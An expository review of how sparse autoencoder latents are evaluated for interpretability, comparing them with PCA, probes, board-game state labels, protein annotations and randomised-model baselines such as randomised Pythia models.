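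The match holds only on average. PCA components differ greatly in variance, so the first few may take most of the K places and be active on many tokens, while others are almost never active. A stricter test would set a separate threshold for each component so that it is active as often as a particular latent.

The top-K control also left out random directions. The July runs tested them, but on an MLP layer rather than the residual stream. The team gave random directions and neurons a negative bias similar in size to the SAE's, which did not noticeably improve their scores on the mixed fragments. SAE latents still scored clearly higher than both on these fragments after their own bias was removed. On random fragments, however, latents without a bias could predict almost nothing, so the threshold set by the bias does contribute to readability.

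Raising the threshold should make a random direction active on fewer tokens without making it more specific, because the direction overlaps slightly with a great many features. The tokens with the largest dot products are those on which many small contributions happen to add up, and they need not have anything in common. This agrees with the finding by Elhage and colleagues that activations in a randomly rotated stream look almost exactly Gaussian. Putting random vectors inside an SAE is a different test, because the rest of the SAE can learn to compensate for them.

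Given these controls, sparsity is unlikely to explain most of the dictionary features' lead over PCA and ICA in the early layers. The evidence is less complete for their lead over random directions in the residual stream.

### Editing the model with latents and principal components

Cunningham and colleagues also compared latents with PCA components by their effects on the model's behaviour. They used the larger Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional stream, on the indirect object identification task. In a typical prompt, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model must complete the sentence with "Bob". A second version replaces Bob with another name, such as Vanessa.

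The aim was to make the model treat the first sentence as if it were the second by changing as few directions as possible. The team ran the model on both sentences and recorded how active each direction was at each token. They then ran the first sentence again and edited the stream at layer 11:

x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ.

Here F is the set of directions to change, fⱼ is one of those directions, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its activations on the first and second sentences. To judge the result, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the edit and its predictions on the second sentence. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

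A search algorithm ordered the directions in each dictionary so that each change usually brought the predictions closer to the target, on average over 50 examples. Reaching a given KL divergence took fewer changes with the SAE than with PCA. The total edit was also smaller, so the SAE's advantage did not come simply from making a few very large changes.

PCA has an advantage once the number of changes no longer matters. If the edit includes all 1,024 components, it turns the first sentence's stream vectors into exactly those of the second, and the divergence falls to zero. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Changing all its latents gives

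x′ = t̂ + (x − x̂),

where t̂ is the reconstruction of the second sentence's vector and x − x̂ is the error left over from the first. That error keeps the predictions from matching completely. SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed less accurately, and their lowest achievable divergence was higher.

This error also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the team replaced the stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. PCA with all its components would leave it unchanged.

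The team also trained a dictionary only to reconstruct its input, by setting the sparsity coefficient α to zero. It had the same architecture as the other SAEs but did not show their advantage over PCA, so the sparsity penalty seems to be necessary for that advantage.

The editing test complements the scores because it does not depend on written descriptions. However, it covers only one simple task, and the comparison did not include random directions or ICA. The search also ran separately on each dictionary, so it had more candidates to choose from when an SAE had more directions than PCA. The result supports the claim that SAEs localise some behaviours better than PCA, but it cannot show that the latents are the units the model uses.

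### PCA and single coordinates in SAEBench

PCA and the raw coordinates remain in use as baselines. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures in *SAEBench*. Most of their results concern layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. Nearly all the components are active on every token, so PCA's L0 is about equal to the dimension of the stream, whereas their SAEs had an L0 of roughly 20 to 1,000.

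They also compared auto-interpretability scores for SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with scores for PCA components, MLP neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream. The SAEs scored significantly higher than all three. Karvonen and colleagues call reading the coordinates directly "a notably weak baseline".

Their scoring method, a form of detection, makes the sparsity problem worse. For each latent, GPT-4o mini judged 14 passages, ten of them random. A dense component with some positive and some negative values will be positive somewhere in almost every 128-token passage. If any positive value counts as activation, a description can hardly separate active passages from inactive ones. The low score would then reflect the component's density as well as its direction. Their PCA baseline also lacks a control like the top-K one used by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two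 comparisons are not equally strict.

The sparse probing test used 35 yes-or-no classification tasks from five datasets, including professions in short biographies, product reviews, news topics and programming languages. Each probe used the one, two or five units whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples. Probing the same number of raw stream coordinates gave an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew considerably as the number of units rose from one to five.

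The 0.65 figure depends on which axes the model happens to have. The selection rule may lower it further, because an outlier axis can show the biggest difference between two groups even if another axis separates them more reliably. The comparison shows that a concept is easier to recover from a few latents than from a few coordinates, but not that the SAE recovers anything an ordinary classifier could not find in the full stream.

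### Ordinary probes on the whole stream

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from sports to grammar, and used the activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

The SAE probes used the latents whose average activations differed most between the two groups, usually 16 or 128 of them. The ordinary probes could use the whole activation vector and included logistic regression, regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

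Logistic regression, which was often the best of these, gives a result that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike selecting a few coordinates. It predicts from a weighted sum w·x, with a penalty on the length of w, and rotating the stream and w together changes neither the sum nor the penalty.

An SAE cannot add information to the residual stream vector, because its latents are computed from that vector. It can help a probe only if the latents make the relevant pattern easier to learn. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

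They expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one group much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same overall result.

A previous study by Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text and did the same for each coordinate of the stream. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this made the baseline too weak, because the stream's coordinates are unlikely to be meaningful units and taking their maxima works poorly. The choice of baseline greatly changed how often SAE probes came out ahead on a random selection of the datasets:

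| SAE probe | Ordinary probes | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe did better |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or learned weighted average over tokens | 8.7% |

In the second row, only the SAE probe can use the whole text. In the third row, ordinary probes can too, and the SAE probe's apparent advantage shrinks by more than half.

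Individual latents could also be narrower than their descriptions implied. One, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its area under the curve fell to 0.64, not far above chance. The description and a score from English text alone would not have revealed that the latent responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a similar warning about BERT.

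Latents did have some practical advantages. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences and helped reveal labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Logistic regression flagged many errors too, but on sentences whose original labels appeared to be wrong, the single latent was more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 latents. Latents also come with ready-made descriptions on public websites, whereas a researcher has to search for text that activates an ordinary probe.

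These results are consistent with SAEBench, because a few latents can contain more usable information about a concept than a few coordinates, even if a classifier with access to all the coordinates does as well or better. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over ordinary probes. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about how useful SAEs are for classification than about whether latents correspond to features.

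## Randomised models tested against board positions and protein annotations

Random directions, PCA and ICA are all applied to the trained model, so measuring what training contributes requires a randomised transformer. When Bricken and colleagues used that control, Claude predicted the shuffled model's latents best, because so many of them activated on a single token. Two later studies avoid this problem by replacing the language-model scorer with labels that exist independently of the dictionary. They compare latents with the positions of pieces on a game board and with biologists' annotations of proteins. In both studies the randomised models scored far lower, although some of the gap comes from the choice of labels.

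### Models that see moves but not the board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two transformers, each with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million chess games between people on Lichess. Both models predict what comes next in a list of moves.

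An Othello token gives the square where a player places a disc. The move also flips any opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times after it is placed. A chess token is a single character in a transcript such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Neither transcript shows the board, so working out what is on a given square late in a game requires information from many earlier moves.

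The trained models seem to track the board. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover nearly the whole position from the residual stream. The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents each. They varied the training method and the sparsity, and reported the best scores. For the control, they trained SAEs on models with the same architecture and random weights.

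Each label is a board state property, a function that returns 1 if a statement about the board is true and 0 if it is false. In chess, 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". In Othello, two colours of disc and 64 squares give 128. The chess labels also include strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check.

Two decisions made these labels harder to guess from the transcript's text alone. The team read activations only at the token just before White's move, which in the chess transcripts is always the full stop after the move number, so a latent that only recognises the current character is useless there. They also ignored chess pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so the place in the transcript is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the first layer of the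 trained chess model, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they did not.

### From one latent to a score

Both of the team's measures use the F1 score. If a latent serves as a detector for some property, its precision P is the share of its active positions in which the property holds, and its recall R is the share of positions with the property in which it is active. Then

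F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. A latent counts as active when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the largest value it reaches on a big sample. The team tried ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9.

Coverage measures whether single latents match single properties:

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_t maxᵢ F1(latent i at threshold t, property g).

For each property g in the set G, the formula takes the F1 of the best latent, and then it averages over properties.

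Board reconstruction allows several latents to share a property. The team used 1,000 games to list, for each latent, every property it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. They used another 1,000 games for testing, and predicted that a property holds whenever any latent with that property on its list is active. They computed the F1 between the predicted and real boards and averaged it over positions.

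Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* works through one chess latent, number 172. When this latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time, rising to 100% when the latent is above 20% of its maximum activation. The latent is therefore listed for "white knight on f3", and in the test games the predicted board has a knight on f3 whenever the latent is active. A black bishop is also on g4 in 79% of the cases where the latent is active at all, which is too few to list the latent for that piece. Above half the maximum activation, the figure rises to 98%, so at that threshold the latent predicts both pieces. It has no precise relationship with any black pawn.

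The same latent could contribute very little to coverage. Suppose it is active in only a tenth of the positions with a white knight on f3 (an invented figure). Its F1 for that property is then 2 × 0.98 × 0.1 / 1.08, or about 0.18, and another latent will probably do better. The low recall doesn't reduce the reconstruction score as long as other latents detect the knight in the remaining positions, so the trained chess model can score much higher on reconstruction than on coverage.

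One reader of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* suggested that latent 172 might respond to a chess opening in which the knight and the bishop usually go to those squares. Neither score can rule this out. An opening is a familiar sequence of characters, so a latent could detect one without representing the board. But if that were enough for a good score, an SAE on a randomised model might score well too.

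### The randomised game models

The best scores for piece and disc positions were as follows:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, randomised model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The differences in reconstruction are very large. Coverage uses the best of thousands of latents for each property, which raises the scores of all the SAEs, including those trained on the randomised model. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs' performance depends on structure that the models learned. They also note that the SAEs perform worse than the probes and may therefore miss some of what the models represent.

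The randomised Othello model's score of 0.08 may come from identifying only the disc just played. The last token gives that disc's square, so a latent for that token can always place one disc correctly. With n discs on the board, predicting that disc alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). Over the positions before White's moves in a full game, this averages between 0.08 and 0.09. The agreement could be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a score of this size doesn't require tracking the board.

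After finishing the paper, Karvonen also scored the neurons of the sixth layer's MLP. The neurons did well, and surprisingly well on coverage in Othello, although the SAEs were better at reconstruction. This comparison is less direct than Bricken and colleagues' one-layer comparison, because these SAEs were trained on the residual stream rather than the neurons' outputs. Still, it suggests that a good part of the board information was available in single neurons without any dictionary.

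The strategic properties give a more mixed result. The next table shows some of them, with the F1 of a linear probe beside the coverage of the best SAE:

| Property, for the player to move | Probe, trained | Probe, randomised | SAE coverage, trained | SAE coverage, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
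| Has a fork (attacks several major pieces at once) | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one's own. The SAE on the trained model has a good detector for it, but the SAE on the randomised model does not. The two SAEs perform almost equally well on the queen. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a property can be easy to predict if it correlates with the move number or with a pattern in the notation. For example, players tend to lose their queens as a game goes on, and castling appears in the transcript as "O-O".

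Average coverage over all 14 strategic concepts is about 0.70 for the trained model and 0.46 for the randomised one. The randomised model reaches about two thirds of the trained model's coverage on strategy, but less than a quarter on piece positions. Someone who tested only queens and castling could have concluded that training hardly matters.

Being able to give check is an odd case, because the randomised model's coverage of 0.52 is well above the 0.19 that a probe achieves on the same activations. This is probably because a latent that is always active can get a high F1 on a common property. If the property holds in a share p of positions, such a latent has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is already 0.52 when p = 0.35. The trained model's 0.54 is therefore no evidence that its SAE found the concept, even though the probe's 0.93 shows that the trained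 stream contains the information. The probe helps distinguish a stream that lacks the information in a linear form from an SAE that has not given it a latent, which coverage alone cannot do.

Being in check needs a different caution, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign three or four characters before the full stop where the team read the activations. The trained model could score 1.00 by carrying that sign forward, without representing where the pieces are. The randomised model fails even at this, presumably because its attention mixes the transcript's characters regardless of importance, and one plus sign is easily lost among hundreds of other characters. Some of the gap between the models may therefore reflect very simple learned operations, such as attending to a character a few positions back.

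The breakdown by property also gives the trained chess model scores of 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction on piece positions. These are lower than the scores in the main results, with no explanation for the difference, but still far above the randomised model's 0.11 and 0.01.

Board games also let researchers run the test in reverse, predicting a latent from the state of the game. Zhiyuan Zhang did this in a 2026 thesis, using decision trees over true-or-false statements about the game. In the first layer, 35.8% of SAE latents had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, but in layer 5 only 6.8% did. Latents in deeper layers were harder to capture in a rule, much as they were harder for GPT-4 to describe in Pythia-70M. The simple latents of the first layer are also the most likely to have counterparts in a randomised model, so a high share of near-perfect rules isn't in itself a sign of learned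 computation.

### Amino acids survive the shuffle

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained to predict hidden amino acids. This version has six layers and a 320-dimensional residual stream. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on the stream after each layer, using 5 million protein sequences.

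They took their labels from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. They used 433 concepts, including binding sites, structural motifs and domains (stretches of a protein with their own structure or function). For each pair of latent and concept, they computed an F1 score at five activation thresholds and kept the highest.

Ordinary recall would have penalised latents that are active on only a small part of a domain. One latent is active on just two positions within a tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives on the 45 test-set proteins with this domain, but it covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, for an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision by amino acid and recall by domain. The latent was active somewhere in each of these domains, so its recall and F1 both rose to 1. A latent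 counted as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on both halves of a sample of 50,000 proteins.

For the control, they shuffled the values within every weight matrix and bias of ESM-2, much as Bricken and colleagues had done, and repeated the whole procedure. They tried only six training settings per layer on the shuffled model, against 20 on the trained one. That handicap is far too small to account for the result:

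| Units | Most units in a layer that match a concept | What they match |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, trained model | 2,548 | up to 143 Swiss-Prot concepts |
| Stream coordinates, trained model | 46 | up to 15 Swiss-Prot concepts |
| Latents, shuffled model | 0 | no Swiss-Prot concepts, but hundreds of latents match a type of amino acid |

The coordinates that Simon and Zou call neurons are the entries of the stream vector, so they form the weak baseline that SAEBench also used. Much of the difference between 46 and 2,548 comes from the size of the dictionary, since the counts are about 14% of the coordinates and 25% of the latents. Dictionary size does not affect the comparison with the shuffled model, because both dictionaries contain 10,240 latents.

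Single-token latents appeared even after the shuffling, as in the one-layer language model, because every glycine still gets the same vector and an SAE can find it. Simon and Zou conclude that the more complex biological concepts require learned weights.

The trained model has single-token latents too, and Simon and Zou found a way to tell them apart from latents that depend on context. Collagen contains long repeats in which every third amino acid is glycine. Three latents were active on glycines in these repeats, and three others were active on glycine in general, with F1 scores for glycine of up to 0.995. When they raised the activation of the repeat latents on a single glycine, the model also predicted glycine more strongly at a masked position three places later. Raising the general glycine latents changed the prediction only at the position where they were raised. The test covered one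 simple pattern in a few sequences, but it separated two kinds of latent that might score equally well on how easy they are to describe.

Fixed labels also have gaps. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of the trained model's latents, and some apparent errors were due to missing annotations. For example, a latent that marks a position in the Nudix box motif was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot didn't list the motif, but another database, InterPro, did.

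To go beyond these annotations, Simon and Zou picked 1,200 latents at random, including ones that matched no concept. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each latent and predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true activations. However, the accuracy of a latent's description correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The two methods evidently measure different things, so a randomised model could fail completely on annotations and still do well on descriptions.

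The closest comparison for images randomises the dictionary but not the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with untrained ones of the same design on four layers of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The comparison relied on inspecting the images that activated rarely active latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 corresponded to clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the untrained SAEs was not always sharp. Without fixed labels to count against, the comparison provides weaker evidence about dictionaries than the game and protein experiments do, and it provides no evidence about what CLIP learned.

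### How far rarity explains the difference

Heap and colleagues found that randomised Pythia language models often scored about as well as trained ones, which was very different from the board game results. They argue that games are a poor guide to language. A concept such as "serendipitous" comes up rarely in text, and this sparsity lines up with meaning, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. An SAE is trained to find directions that are seldom active, so in language it may find meaningful ones whether or not the model has learned anything. In chess, the rare directions may not match the useful concepts.

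The part of this argument about rarity does not fit the results well. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so no more than about 4% of the 768 piece properties can hold at once, yet they were almost impossible to recover from the randomised model. That model's coverage of en passant, which is rare, was 0.06, while the trained model's SAE perfectly detected check, which is more common. The protein results don't fit well either, since 45 of the 25,000 test proteins were tyrosine recombinases and no Swiss-Prot concept, however rare, was detected after the shuffling.

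The linear probe results are even harder to reconcile with the rarity explanation. Probes are trained on labels, and this training does not favour rare concepts, yet the probe F1 for chess piece positions fell from 0.98 on the trained model to 0.26 on the randomised one. Most of the information was therefore not available in linear form, so no SAE could have found it. Rarity cannot explain the probe's failure, although it could explain why an SAE overlooks a concept that a probe can read, as may have happened with the ability to give check in the trained model.

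The other part of the argument, that sparse structure in language lines up with meaning, is much stronger. A word is often only one or two tokens and already has a meaning. A description such as "the word serendipitous" can therefore be complete and accurate for a latent that only tracks the token's embedding through a randomised network. A single character of chess notation gives very little information about the board, and a single amino acid is not a binding site. The labels in both studies therefore gave almost no credit for single-token latents, the kind that randomised models produce most readily. If Swiss-Prot had included the concept "this amino acid is glycine", the shuffled ESM-2 would not have scored zero.

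On this reading, the game and protein results are compatible with similar description scores for trained and randomised language models, because the two kinds of test give high scores to different latents. This could be checked fairly easily by having Claude describe the shuffled protein model's latents with the same prompts that Simon and Zou used for the trained model. The amino acid latents should then score well. The reverse test, on a language model, would need labels that can't be inferred from any single token, such as which of two people a pronoun refers to.

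## Randomised Pythia models: similar scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the description test on the residual streams of randomised and trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many comparisons, written descriptions predicted the latents of randomised networks about as well as those of trained ones. Human raters of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, by contrast, had given clearly higher ratings to the trained network.

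### Five versions of each model

For each model size, they trained SAEs on five versions of the transformer:

| Version | Token embeddings | Attention and MLP weights | Does a token always get the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained | yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, with matched mean and variance | random, with matched mean and variance | yes |
| Re-randomised, keeping embeddings | trained | random, with matched mean and variance | yes |
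| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values | yes |
| Control | replaced by new noise at every token | trained | no |

In the re-randomised versions, the new weights come from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace. This keeps the overall size of each matrix. If a trained matrix W has n entries with mean μ and variance σ², and W′ is its random replacement, then

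E[Σ W′ᵢⱼ²] = n(μ² + σ²) = Σ Wᵢⱼ².

The size of the weights matters because larger weights make the residual stream grow faster from layer to layer. Drawing the weights at random destroys all the relationships between them. It also removes any unusually large individual weights, which Bricken and colleagues' shuffling would have kept in different positions.

Resampling the embeddings still leaves each token with one fixed vector, but the vectors for "make" and "making" are no more alike than those for any other two tokens. The version that keeps the trained embeddings preserves the similarities the model learned between related tokens. It also keeps the final matrix that produces the next-token scores, but that matrix acts only after the last layer, so it can't affect the SAEs.

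The step-0 version uses the weights Pythia's developers saved before training. Using it helps rule out results caused by a quirk of the resampling, although its weights can differ greatly in size from the trained ones.

The control keeps the trained weights but replaces a token's embedding with a new vector of Gaussian noise each time the token occurs. Nothing in the residual stream can then depend on which words a passage contains, so no description of the words should predict a latent's activity better than chance. The control therefore checks that the scoring procedure does not give high scores to everything. It is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of training, because a randomised model can score far above it just by giving each token a consistent vector.

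### The dictionaries and the scorer

Heap and colleagues trained an SAE at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each SAE kept the k = 32 largest latents on each token and was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public text collection. With an expansion factor of 64, each SAE had 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B, which has a wider residual stream.

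They then picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B described each latent and scored the descriptions. The first version of their paper reports only fuzzing scores, and the later version adds detection scores. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same scoring software, and its sample sizes give an idea of what is usual. For each latent, the describing model received 40 passages of 32 tokens, drawn from the latent's whole activation range, and the scorer classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. With 100 passages, the measured score of a single latent has a standard error of about 0.04 if its true score is 0.85.

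### Scores by model size and depth

Heap and colleagues present the average scores only in charts, so the comparisons here are read from those. The control stays near 0.5 for every model size, and the three randomised versions score much closer to the trained model than to the control. The gap between trained and randomised models is larger in the smallest models. Detection scores follow the same general pattern as fuzzing scores.

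Scores rise with model size for every version except the control. In the three smallest models, scores generally fall from early layers to late ones, as Cunningham and colleagues' simulation scores did on Pythia-70M. Pythia-1B shows no overall decline. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores fall in the later layers.

For Pythia-6.9B, the later version of the paper also prints the fuzzing scores of 16 randomly chosen latents per version, two from each layer studied. They average as follows:

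| Version | All 16 latents | Layers 0 to 12 | Layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Re-randomised, keeping embeddings | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The overall averages are almost equal, but the trained model scores higher in the earlier layers and lower in the later ones. Each figure by depth comes from only eight latents, and none of these gaps is much larger than two standard errors. Most are smaller. But the trained model's decline with depth matches the curves for 100 latents, so training may change how readability varies with depth even when it barely changes the average over all layers.

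### Descriptions that do not fit their scores

The printed latents also show that a score can be only loosely related to the quality of a description. One latent from layer 28 of the trained model is active in five passages, all about Procter & Gamble. Llama described it as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the description scored 0.71. A description naming the company would presumably have scored much higher.

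The opposite happened in layer 16 of the model with every weight resampled. The printed passages for one latent all contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Llama's description of the latent, "polite expressions of gratitude", still scored 0.95. In the model that kept its embeddings, the description of a latent active on parts of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted" is about the token "ol" and scored 0.93.

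Llama may have been given other passages when it wrote these descriptions, so the mismatch could be less extreme than it looks. The scorer may also sometimes succeed without the description. If it judges several passages together, it could guess that the ones sharing a marked token are correct. This would help a lot with randomised models, whose latents tend to activate on one token or a few, but not with the control, whose latents have no preferred tokens. A test with deliberately wrong descriptions would show how much of the score depends on their content, but the study does not include one.

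### Reconstruction and the cross-entropy score

Heap and colleagues also compared how well the SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, using explained variance and the cosine similarity between each activation vector and its reconstruction. The randomised models again generally scored closer to the trained model than to the control, which often did far worse. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise has the least structure for an SAE to exploit, because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance.

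The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, most clearly in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. This is probably because the resampling matched the size of the weights to those of the trained model. If step-0 weights were the only baseline, some of the differences from the trained model could reflect only a change in the scale of the weights.

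One standard measure is meaningless for randomised models. The cross-entropy score tests whether a model can still predict text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its stream. Let L be the model's ordinary prediction loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ its loss with the stream set to zero. The score is usually

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L),

so 1 means that the reconstruction does no damage and 0 means that it is no better than zeros. Suppose a trained model has L = 3 and L₀ = 11. If the reconstruction raises the loss to 3.4, the score is 0.95.

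A randomised model predicts badly whatever its residual stream contains. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. In an invented example where a randomised model has L = 10.9 and L₀ = 10.8, a reconstruction with a loss of 10.85 scores 0.5, while one with a loss of 10.95 scores 1.5. The difference between these two losses is negligible in practice, but the scores are far apart because the denominator, the difference between L and L₀, is so small. Heap and colleagues accordingly say that the measure makes sense only for the trained model. The randomised comparison therefore lacks a reconstruction measure that reflects how the network uses its activations.

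### Checks on the SAEs

An SAE trained on too little data might find only the simplest latents in any model, which would make trained and randomised models look alike. To test this, Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with one billion tokens, ten times as many as before. The results were qualitatively similar.

They also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only one million tokens, and these reconstructed the stream much less accurately than SAEs trained on a billion. Their auto-interpretability scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and fell sharply with depth. So training a dictionary poorly can lower these scores, even though leaving the transformer untrained often doesn't.

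They measured uncertainty with five random seeds for Pythia-70M but not for the larger models, so there is no direct measure of how much the near-equal scores in the largest model would change with another SAE. They estimated that one version of Pythia-70M took about an hour on a single GPU, while one version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours.

Changing the SAE's settings made little difference. The trained and randomised versions of Pythia-160M kept their relative order on the standard measures across expansion factors from 16 to 128 and values of k from 16 to 32. A more extreme test on Pythia-1B used SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and k = 4, so they had 4,096 latents instead of 131,072, and only four could be active on a token. These SAEs reconstructed the stream clearly worse, but their auto-interpretability scores remained similar to those of the full-sized SAEs on both trained and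 randomised models.

Each auto-interpretability score applies to a single latent, so a dictionary can contain a few thousand easily described latents and still miss most of what is in the residual stream. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a dictionary is complete.

The small SAEs also make it less likely that dictionary size alone explains why scores rise with model size. On Pythia-1B, a dictionary 32 times smaller scored about the same. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs get larger, because each latent has to explain less of the input. The result does not rule out their explanation, because the lower k might have offset the smaller dictionary by keeping only the strongest latents.

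### What a tie over 100 latents can show

The 16 printed scores for a single version have a standard deviation of about 0.11 or 0.12. If that holds for the larger samples, an average over 100 latents has a standard error of a little over 0.01, and two such averages can easily differ by 0.03 just because of which latents were sampled. There could therefore be a small real difference in either direction even when two versions tie at one layer. Similar results at many layers reduce this uncertainty, but they don't average out errors that the scoring procedure introduces at every layer.

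Scoring closer to the trained model than to the control is also an easy standard to meet. If the trained model scores 0.85 and the control scores 0.50, any score above 0.675 meets it, so a randomised model could score 0.15 lower than the trained model and still meet it.

Averages can also hide a small group of unusual latents. Suppose 1% of the latents in a trained model's dictionary, or about 2,600 in Pythia-6.9B, represent something complicated that training created. A random sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing all of them, and including one or two would hardly change the average. Even a much larger sample would not help if these latents were exactly as easy to describe as the ones they replaced.

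The tie is nevertheless strong evidence against treating high auto-interpretability scores as a sign that an SAE has found the features a model uses, as researchers had done. A network with random weights has learned no such features, yet its latents can reach the same scores. This conclusion holds even if the trained and randomised averages aren't exactly equal, as long as randomised models often reach scores that a researcher would count as good, and 0.85 is well within that range.

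Heap and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two dictionaries contain different kinds of latents despite their similar scores. Latents from randomised models stay tied to a small number of tokens at every depth, while those from trained models become less tied to specific tokens in deeper layers.

### A narrower claim in the published version

The January 2025 version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to its abstract, random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents. The introduction goes further and suggests that SAEs provide only limited insight into the computational structure a model has learned.

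The title can mean either that an SAE can find genuine structure in a random network, such as the identity of its input tokens, or that SAEs are unreliable because they give an interpretation of anything. The second reading made the paper look like a direct challenge to the use of SAEs, although even the paper's first version left open the possibility that the scores did not measure how abstract a latent is.

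A commenter on the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that all three latents sampled from the random model in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens. The commenter considered the work a valid contribution and summarised Twitter replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

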